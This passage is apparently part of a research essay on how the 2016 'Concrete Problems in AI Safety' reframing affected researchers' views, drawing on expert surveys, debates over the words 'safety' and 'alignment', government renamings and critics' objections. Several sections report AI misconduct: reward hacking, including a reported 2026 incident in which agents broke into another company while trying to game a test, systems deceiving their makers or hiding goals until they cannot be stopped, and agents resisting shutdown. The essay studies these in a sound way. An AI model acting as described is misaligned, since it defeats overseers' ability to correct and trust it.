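The study also left out "Concrete Problems" and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". It supports the translators' view that researchers prefer a certain style, but it did not test whether the translators' own papers persuaded anyone.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to testing persuasion. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Each participant rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were Russell's Edge reply, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner that described a dramatic near future, and a magazine article that did not mention artificial general intelligence or existential risk.

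Participants liked Russell's passage best, but Field found no statistically significant effect from any of the passages. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The result still counts against the idea that a few pages by a respected author would change most researchers' minds.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms.

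| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

According to the abstract, only 21 per cent of participants had even heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well. The figure for scalable oversight, or scalable supervision, is more surprising, because the problem was one of the five in "Concrete Problems" yet was hardly better known than a term from the philosophers. Some participants may have known the same research under another name, such as learning from human feedback.

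People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and Field recruited some participants from an AI safety fellowship.

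In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the participants agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone can think that a risk deserves research and that other people exaggerate it.

### Four surveys over eight years

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first survey is a useful baseline because it ran around when "Concrete Problems" came out. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that survey in December 2024. About 10 per cent of the recipients replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI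 Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

The answers to two questions show different patterns. One asked when machines would be 50 per cent likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures below for the second question, except the last, which Portfolio reports.

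| Survey | Respondents | Date for machines to do every task | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2059 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 72% |

The samples differ slightly because AI Impacts drew on two conferences in 2022 and six publication venues in 2023. It also defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so people could support it for reasons unrelated to extinction. AI Impacts asked about raising the current priority of safety research, so support could have grown even if the answers stayed the same, provided the field was growing.

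AI Impacts also showed some respondents Russell's argument about variables that an objective leaves out, and asked whether the problem it describes is important. In 2016, 39 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. In 2023, 54 per cent did. However, Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem now than on other problems in AI.

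The surveys asked about catastrophe separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can double the median.

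Researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers in December 2024 ran from 1 to 25 per cent. Even 10 per cent is a high probability for something that might kill everyone. But it is well short of Bostrom's claim that extinction could easily be the outcome, and the figure covers any route to disaster, including misuse.

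When AI Impacts asked about particular dangers over the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the danger the translation was originally about. Portfolio also mentions a different survey, in which over 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words and 3 per cent named existential risk. The surveys do not contradict each other, because someone can name a more immediate worry first and still take a 10 per cent risk seriously, but few researchers seem to have made existential risk their main concern.

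The answers AI Impacts received depended heavily on how it phrased its questions. When it asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the expected date moved from 2042 to 2098. Who takes part also makes a large difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The audience at the public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question about extinction.

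### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of the links in their co-author network of safety and ethics researchers joined people in the same category. Only 16.9 per cent of the pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the categories at random. If the translation had made safety a normal part of machine learning, safety researchers might have been expected to work more with others who study the harms of AI.

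The separation may be less severe than these figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields. The network also shows only who wrote papers together, not who read whose work. The links between the two groups seem to depend heavily on a few authors, but this mostly reflects the general shape of the network rather than a divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the groups, but the figure was still 53 per cent when categories were assigned at random.

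*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and found that the technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines. The translation gave safety researchers problems they could work on entirely within machine learning, but neither study shows that it caused the separation. The two groups also had different origins and disagreed about which harms mattered most.

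### What else could have changed their minds

Large language models are the most obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI released one called GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. If ChatGPT was the main cause, attitudes should have changed suddenly after 2022, even among researchers who had never read a safety paper. Researchers' forecasts did change suddenly. The date by which they expected machines to be able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by twelve years in little more than a year.

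Support for safety research, by contrast, rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022 and by only 1 point over the following year, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. This timing is the best evidence that recasting AI risk as machine learning problems persuaded researchers. But the increase could also have come from GPT-3, which appeared between the first two surveys, or from growing publicity about biased software, which would have led people to support safety research in the broad sense.

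Public warnings are another possible explanation. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, began to warn prominently about extinction, and both signed a statement that compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. These warnings came too late to explain the rise before 2022, but they could have contributed to the higher extinction estimates in 2024. However, the median had not yet moved in October 2023, months after the statement.

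A commenter proposed swapping authors' names to test whether famous names matter more than arguments. If they do, the same text should persuade more people when a famous researcher appears to have written it. Gates thought status probably mattered, but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers to run the test.

Funding could have produced more safety papers without changing anyone's beliefs. If so, the papers should be concentrated where the grants are, and their authors should be no more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. The surveys do not link respondents' answers to their funding, so nobody can check this. The effect of funding is also hard to separate from the effect of recasting AI risk as machine learning problems, because "Concrete Problems" helped Open Philanthropy find projects, and the funding then gave researchers a reason to work on them.

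Finally, researchers may have responded to what AI systems did. If so, concern should have risen after well-known incidents, especially among people who had previously asked for evidence. The most dramatic incidents happened in 2026, too late to affect any of the four surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how some 700 OpenAI agents hacked into another company that summer. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But both men worked on alignment long before the attack, so their warnings do not show that it persuaded anyone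 new.

The attack looks a lot like one of the problems in Christiano's 2016 paper. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report, investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test scored them so they could game it. Researchers already called this reward hacking and had years of smaller examples. That may have helped them see the attack as part of a pattern rather than an isolated bug, though a break-in at another company would have alarmed people anyway.

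There is little survey evidence from after these incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly. In December 2024, 34 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents preferred a slower pace, but the questions and samples differ too much to treat this as an increase.

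In the summer of 2025, before the attack, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI systems that improve AI. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, a concern close to Good's intelligence explosion. The sample was small and selected, however, and the interviews were about that subject. Researchers at the leading AI companies took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than academics did, although academics were the main audience for the recasting of AI risk as machine learning problems.

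## How the meanings of "safety" and "alignment" changed after 2018

In Field's survey, 47 per cent of the participants said they knew "the AI alignment problem" well or fairly well, but they may not all have had the same problem in mind. By then researchers used "alignment" when discussing both superintelligent machines with the wrong goals and chatbots that ignore instructions. "AI safety" had broadened in a similar way some years earlier.

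A term can broaden like this without anyone misusing it.

1. People with an unusual concern choose a word that others can accept. Nobody objects to safety, for example, and engineers already work on it.
2. Newcomers use the word for their own work, which it describes accurately.
3. The founders find that the word no longer tells people what they are worried about, so they introduce a narrower one. If the narrower word becomes popular, the same thing can happen again.

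### Krueger's account of "safety"

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on existential risk, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that people with his concerns adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make the subject respectable. They included problems such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing, and he cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. He thinks this partly worked. Krueger was a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, and his fellow director, Yarin Gal, described his own field as AI safety but left out the word "existential".

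According to Krueger, people had popularised the term "existential safety" to fight this dilution. He had helped to popularise it in a 2020 paper with Andrew Critch of Berkeley. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praises Critch for separating "existential safety" from safety in general. Critch also preferred to discuss "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that could transform the world and that people could not stop, because a system might be that dangerous without being more intelligent than people in every way.

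Some researchers had tried to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety instead. Krueger disliked this distinction because it implied existential risk was far off. It also grouped research on fairness and transparency with research on car crashes, although the two topics had little to do with each other and different people worked on them.

"Alignment" looked like a better way to recover the narrow meaning. The LessWrong post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* favored the term as a way to separate existential risk from the wider ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to cover, but reported seeing this usage only among people from LessWrong's own community. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that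 crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

His account relies on his own memories and conversations, not on a count of how often people used each word in each sense. It fits Muehlhauser's reasons for choosing "AGI safety" in 2014, but "Concrete Problems" was also meant to lead to experiments that could prove its claims wrong, so respectability was not its only aim.

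### Language models and "alignment"

The meaning of "alignment" broadened after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Krueger's second essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), explains that GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. It could do tasks such as translation, but the user had to write the request as an unfinished document. For example, someone who wanted the French word for "apple" could type a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then write "apple", and GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme".

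Researchers then trained models to respond to ordinary requests, partly with human-feedback methods that Christiano and Amodei had helped develop. In 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, as alignment work. Companies needed such training to turn a language model into a product that anyone could use. According to Krueger, a problem that many researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their field almost overnight, and they began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

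Krueger says that people invented the term "alignment" for the harder problem of making an AI system share someone's preferences so closely that the person could safely hand over responsibility to it. But Christiano has pointed out that Russell and MIRI both defined alignment as pursuing what is good for people, which is a much broader goal than not killing them. Yudkowsky used the term for all research on making advanced AI produce good outcomes in the real world. Christiano thought this was a terrible definition, since nearly everyone in AI believes their work helps produce good outcomes. He had little sympathy when Yudkowsky later complained that the meaning had drifted. The founders had never agreed on a narrow meaning, so newcomers were only partly responsible for the confusion.

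### Four things "aligned" can mean

People now use "aligned" in at least four senses.

| What "aligned" means | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows instructions | A user asks for the French word for "apple", and the model answers "pomme" | It may follow an instruction too literally |
| It tries to do what the user intends | A user asks for the cheapest flight, and the assistant avoids one with a 30-hour stopover | The user may intend something harmful |
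| It has good values | An assistant refuses to help a man empty his mother's bank account | Its values may differ slightly from other people's, or it may be pretending |
| It is safe to trust with power | A system runs a power grid for years and always lets the engineers overrule it | People may have no way to know this in advance |

The first two senses are easy to confuse because a model that fails at a task may not understand the task or may not be trying to do it. Christiano would say that teaching a model to understand instructions makes it more capable, while training it to follow instructions it already understands makes it more aligned. A tester who sees only a bad answer may not know which kind of training the model needs.

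Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 ordinary requests, finds that it follows 999, and announces that the model is aligned. The announcement is nearly true if "aligned" means that the model follows instructions, but it may be false if the word means that the model has good values, because a model that does almost anything people ask might also help someone forge a will.

The test gives even less reason to trust the model with power. A chatbot stops after each answer, so its user has a chance to catch the one mistake in a thousand. An agent might take 1,000 steps before anyone checks its work. If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, the agent has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. Krueger says the real question is how aligned a system has to be, and that nobody knows the answer.

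Krueger also separates alignment from what he calls the assurance problem, which is how to tell whether a system is aligned. Developers reward some of a model's behaviour, much as someone trains a dog with treats, rather than writing goals into its code. They then infer from its behaviour what it has learned. Krueger says that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them. He thinks assurance may be much harder than alignment, and expects the problem to get worse if companies use AI to build more advanced AI that works in an entirely different way.

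Even a system that reliably did what its owner intended could be bad for everyone else. Krueger worries about AI that serves companies that care about profit rather than people, and about small groups that might use AI to seize power. One contributor to the AI Alignment Forum argued that if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon, even though each person's intelligence would still serve that person's intentions. The same contributor thought that slightly better alignment might mainly increase demand for AI.

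### Later names

Researchers have tried to separate these meanings by coining new terms. Christiano began to say "intent alignment" after another researcher complained that his definition of "alignment" clashed with the broader one. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes "aimability" for making AI do what its makers or users intend, and "goalcraft" for deciding which goals would be good. It compares using "alignment" for both to having one name for people who design car engines and people who write navigation software. Informal polls on Twitter had split about evenly between the two meanings.

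According to the proposal, the missing word also matters because researchers can work on aimability, improve a score and publish a paper, while those who want to ask what a powerful system should aim at have no name for their subject. But many machine learning researchers would avoid that question whatever it was called, because they have no obvious way to score an answer.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is the bluntest of the new names. It describes the outcome its users want to prevent, so nobody could think it means improving a chatbot's answers. In March 2023, a post on MIRI's website (2023) used the phrase "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", so at least one writer felt that "alignment" alone was no longer clear enough. Christiano called the name amusing and was sympathetic to using it for work on stopping AI from deliberately killing everyone.

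The phrase can be inaccurate too, because some people who worry about existential risk expect AI to take control without killing literally everyone. A critic on LessWrong argued that people should use it only if they are confident that AI will kill everyone. It also sounds even more whimsical than "Friendly AI", which Muehlhauser had wanted to replace partly because it sounded whimsical. The whimsy may keep the phrase's meaning from broadening, since hardly anyone would use it to describe ordinary software research, but it also means that few academics or officials are likely to adopt it.

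In an Alignment Forum discussion of these names, one commenter doubted that any choice of words could solve the problem. The commenter argued that a mainstream term can refer reliably to catastrophic risk only if the idea of catastrophic risk is itself mainstream. Until then, the commenter expected any popular term to lose its meaning, and thought that even "catastrophic risk" might come to include accidents that killed a few dozen people.

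### Governments drop "safety"

While researchers were looking for narrower terms, governments began to abandon "safety" for political reasons. Krueger says the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry associated the word with "wokeness" and used that association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because early safety work on language models had often tried to reduce racial and gender bias. He is unsure how well the tactic worked, but says it led some people to talk about "AI security" instead.

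Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalls that the institute's early concerns included chemical and biological weapons and humanity losing control of a superintelligence. eWeek adds that it set out to "explore all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks it will study.

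Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both remarks suggest that it had not been doing much about bias. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute launched the Alignment Project that summer. Britain had dropped the word "safety" and the commitment to study social harms, but it still worried about losing control of AI. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the technology industry, objected that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI, which bring serious risks of their own.

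The American change came with a more hostile explanation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department said the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not mention the risk of people losing control of AI, which would have been hard to call "demonstrable" because nobody can demonstrate the risk from a superintelligent system before one exists.

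Even so, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* interpreted the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published the following year, partly supports this. The centre was still testing the most advanced models, and Christiano was still its head of AI safety. But the White House had removed its new director after four days, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. These decisions probably affected the centre's work more than its new name did.

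Other bodies later dropped "safety" from their names too. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). An American consortium of companies and universities made the same change in 2026. One of its six new groups will still work on bias and other limitations of generative AI, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

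By October 2026 CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Bostrom had used the word to mean a machine far more capable than people, and "Concrete Problems" avoided it in 2016 because it made the subject sound speculative.

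### The case for a broad meaning

Most of these complaints assume that "AI safety" once had a proper, narrow meaning and then lost it. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning. They argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI, so work on bias, invasions of privacy and false information belongs to the field as much as work on extinction does. They cite "Concrete Problems" in support, because it defined its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour without saying how large the harm had to be.

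They think this is more than a quarrel about words, because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them governments consult. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophes, officials who want advice on it may never hear from people who study discrimination.

The first argument for a broad definition is that the field is held together by the aim of preventing harm. Philosophers who ask whether machines would seek power have little else in common with engineers who detect unusual inputs. A definition limited to future catastrophes would exclude much of the field's main work, including research on making existing models harder to trick. It would also separate problems that have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both. Some feared catastrophes are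 also larger versions of familiar harms. AI that permanently deprived people of political power might do it by undermining elections, which researchers on social harms already study.

Second, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would reduce harm more effectively. Its researchers would choose projects only by how much harm they were likely to prevent, whereas a field devoted to catastrophe would give some useful projects a low priority from the start. In that narrower field, if two teams ran the same experiment on an existing model, only the team that added a paragraph about superintelligence would count as doing safety research. They also warn that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on its current products.

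They deny that their definition includes everything, since it leaves out work on whether an AI system's use of power is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could improve people's lives. They also reject defining safety by engineering methods, because this would exclude philosophy and much work on government policy. They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to share conferences and journals, companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to support work that never mentions existential risk.

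Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a field would stop favouring catastrophic risks automatically but would not neglect them. Work on these risks would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not.

Krueger's history suggests how he might answer Harding and Kirk-Giannini, though he does not discuss their paper. People who worried about extinction had already tried including everyone, and then needed another word for that worry. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, but people can specialise within a shared field, as cancer researchers do within medicine when they hold their own conferences.

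Others who worry about existential risk have argued that nearly everyone in AI already wants it to have good results, so the danger of extinction is what needs extra attention. This is a reason to keep a separate name for that danger, but not necessarily to reserve the word "safety" for it. One participant in these debates asked whether we would call an AI system safe if it could never conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year. Most people would not, and a researcher who did would mislead them.

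The argument about priorities is less convincing. A field that always chose the projects that prevented the most harm would do well almost by definition, but researchers have to estimate the harm. Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 lives and another would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the second would save 8,000 lives on average. If the reduction were one in 10 million, it would save only 800. Nobody can measure such a small change, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that exist. Researchers in a broad field might therefore favour work on present harms because those harms are easier to measure, even if everyone were trying to choose projects on merit.

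Christiano has suggested using "AI safety" for reducing any harm from AI and "AI existential safety" for preventing an existential catastrophe. This would let both groups say what they mean, but funders would still have to decide how much to give each.

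## What the research problems left out

A more serious complaint than unclear names is that the research itself leaves out important parts of AI risk. Some of the people most worried about extinction say that when researchers divided the argument about AI risk into problems, they kept the parts they could study and dropped the parts that made the conclusion frightening. Other critics, who mostly study harms that have already happened, say the same problems leave out the companies and people behind real accidents.

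### The premises and the five problems

Bostrom's last premise, that people could not correct a far more capable agent, combined the claims that the agent might deceive its makers, that its abilities might grow faster than they could respond, and that the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from. Bostrom also discussed developers who neglect safety because they are racing each other. The table compares these concerns with the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016.

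| Original premise | Nearest of the five problems | What remained | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals can vary independently | Side effects and reward hacking assume it | A perfect learner can pursue a bad objective | The claim about superhuman minds |
| Most stated goals omit things people value | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable supervision | Nearly all of it | Extinction as a possible result |
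| Very different goals favour the same means | Reward hacking | An agent might tamper with its reward, or coerce the person who supplies it | Gathering resources and resisting shutdown as general tendencies |
| A capable system would deceive its makers | Reward hacking | An agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it | An agent that behaves well until nobody can stop it |
| There is no second attempt | Safe exploration | A bad action can destroy the agent or trap it | A mistake that nobody survives to study |
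| Abilities grow rapidly | Distributional shift, loosely | The world can differ from the training data | A system that changes faster than people can test it |
| Competition makes developers careless | None | Nothing | All of it |

The paper's discussion of deception went slightly beyond one trip wire. Amodei and colleagues also suggested training an agent to act in ways that let an observer work out its goal. They proposed a second agent that would search for cases where the first claimed a high reward but a person would give a low one. The second agent, they said, would have to be the more powerful of the two, which brings back Bostrom's difficulty, since somebody then has to trust the more powerful agent. A researcher could have learned something about deception by working on either idea, but each got only a few lines, and none of the experiments in the paper tested them.

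The paper and Bostrom differ mainly in degree on whether developers can correct a failure and try again. Amodei and colleagues wrote that reward hacking in simple systems could be "corrected without too much harm" as developers improved them, and that correction might get harder with agents that act over longer periods. Bostrom thought that at some point correction would become impossible. A reader of the paper would expect an engineering problem that gradually gets worse, and would have no reason to prepare for a point after which developers could no longer fix it.

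Competition between companies is missing because it isn't about how a system learns. The cleaning robot has one owner, who is in no hurry. Even a perfect penalty for side effects would not help if a company left it out to finish before its rivals.

Later work restored some of what the 2016 list left out. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about competition in 2021, and Steinhardt and then Ngo and colleagues returned to deception. The charge of dilution is therefore much stronger against the 2016 list than against the work that followed.

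### Critics who feared extinction

In June 2022, *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky said that the AI safety field was making no meaningful progress on the problems that mattered, and he partly blamed its incentives. In his view, nearly everyone in the field worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. This is a hostile description of the kind of work that "Concrete Problems" had set out to make possible.

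One of his technical arguments is an extreme case of distributional shift. Developers cannot safely train a system by giving it a real chance to take control and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safer situations and hope that its behaviour carries over. The 2016 paper's method of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data would not help, because no training examples would resemble a real chance to take control. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the method breaks down unless the training data and the new data are close. Their proposed experiment, on noisy and accented speech, involved a much smaller gap.

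The usual defence of the recast problems is Amodei's point that methods need feedback. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* echoes much of Yudkowsky's alarm, arguing that existing methods rely on human supervision and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman systems reliably. But it calls this "an ML problem" and predicts that researchers will do real science on it as models improve.

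This defence works if dangerous failures appear first in a milder form. Reward hacking did, since researchers saw it in a boat race years before they saw it in programs that write software. A system that hides its goals until it can win might give no such warning, or give one only shortly before it mattered. Researchers can also get feedback without experiments. Soares and colleagues learned that their shutdown formulas failed when somebody thought of a case in which the agent would press its own shutdown button.

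Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made a related complaint a month after Yudkowsky. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that many of them "route around the key problem", which he called the "sharp left turn". In his view, a system's abilities would at some stage begin to extend to almost everything, while its good behaviour would not extend nearly so well. People who hold this view often compare it to human evolution, in which the sex drive was a good way to get our ancestors to have children until their descendants became clever enough to invent contraception.

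*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* also claims that an AI system able to do science would probably vastly outperform people, either immediately or very soon afterwards. If so, methods that worked on one year's models might fail on the next year's, with little time to find out why.

Amodei would reply that solutions to small problems may carry over to larger ones. His best example is learning from human feedback, which began with simulated robots and video games and later worked on far more capable language models. The method's main fault also persisted in those models, which learn to please their judges.

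Soares could accept all of this. He predicted a break at some later stage, so both sides expect success before then. Models have become much more capable since 2022, and developers have found plenty of bad behaviour to correct, but not the sudden and general collapse he described. That counts a little against his prediction, though not much if models have not yet reached the stage he had in mind.

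Critch had already made a similar complaint in a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, where he scored research areas out of ten for how much they would help existential safety.

| Research area | Critch's score | Nearest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | Distributional shift |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | Scalable supervision |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | Negative side effects |
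| Fairness | 6 | None |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 8 | None |
| Accountability | 8 | None |

He gave some areas low scores partly because he expected companies to pay for them anyway. A firm that sells speech recognition wants it to work on unfamiliar accents, whether or not anyone there worries about extinction. He was also more concerned about interactions among many companies, governments and AI systems than about one system disobeying one owner, so he valued accountability highly. The scores are one person's judgments, and nobody can check whether robustness deserves a 1 or a 5. Still, it is striking that someone so concerned about extinction rated fairness, which many people associate with the other side of the field, above three of the 2016 problems.

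Hendrycks's case for a large field is the best answer to Critch. Suppose half of a field's 100 researchers work on the neglected premises. If the field grows to 3,000 and only 5 per cent work on those premises, their share falls by nine-tenths, but their number triples from 50 to 150. This dilution is harmless by itself, but it does harm if the newcomers attract money and talent that would otherwise have gone to the harder questions, or if funders cannot tell the two kinds of work apart. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. "Nobody's on the ball" cites an estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in all, so even if all of them had worked on the hardest questions, the number would have been small.

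### Critics who looked at real accidents

The 2016 paper was about accidents, but its main example was an imaginary robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the 2016 paper's five problems with actual failures.

For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could go back and check what operators had been doing, but American accident investigators found that "they rarely did so" and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". An engineer who compared the crash to the gridworld in which an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is away might miss this and conclude that Uber lacked a way to supervise its operators.

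In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment, so the car was interruptible in the ordinary sense. He did nothing, and investigators found that he had relied too much on the system and had not understood its limits. The off-switch theorems allow for a person who makes the wrong choice, but they are less useful when a person has stopped paying attention because the machine usually works.

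Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable supervision is a cancer advice system that IBM built for a Texas hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the system from learning from patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and published studies. In 2018 regulators approved a very effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the system's advice. By the time the project ended, no doctor had trusted the system enough to use it on a patient.

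Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with a lawsuit over film-rental records that Netflix had released for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company gained from better recommendations, while its customers lost some privacy. Raji and Dobbe point out that this was a conflict between people with different amounts of power, and that it is misleading to describe such a conflict as a designer's good intentions going wrong.

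Some of these cases fit their headings badly. The Uber was not trying a risky manoeuvre to see what would happen. Distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe left out, might describe the Tesla's mistake better than safe exploration does. Netflix released its records itself, before any AI agent had acted. Raji and Dobbe selected the cases, and there are only a few, so we cannot infer from them how often the 2016 problems would describe an accident correctly.

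The two crashes still support their main point, because in both a technical safeguard existed but nobody was responsible for using it. This also matters to people worried about extinction. Bostrom expected people to lose control to an agent that outwitted them, but they could also lose it to a much less capable one that nobody was watching. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later applied the methods of system safety, a branch of engineering that considers organisations as well as machines, to an international report on AI.

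Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, add that researchers gain authority over a public problem by presenting it as technically tractable. In their account, AI safety researchers start from a fear of extinction and turn it into problems of forecasting and value alignment, without asking enough about the institutions that would own and use the machines. The cleaning robot example illustrates this omission, since nobody in the robot's office disagrees about what clean means. When people do disagree, somebody has to decide whose objective the system gets, and a better method of learning objectives does not settle that.

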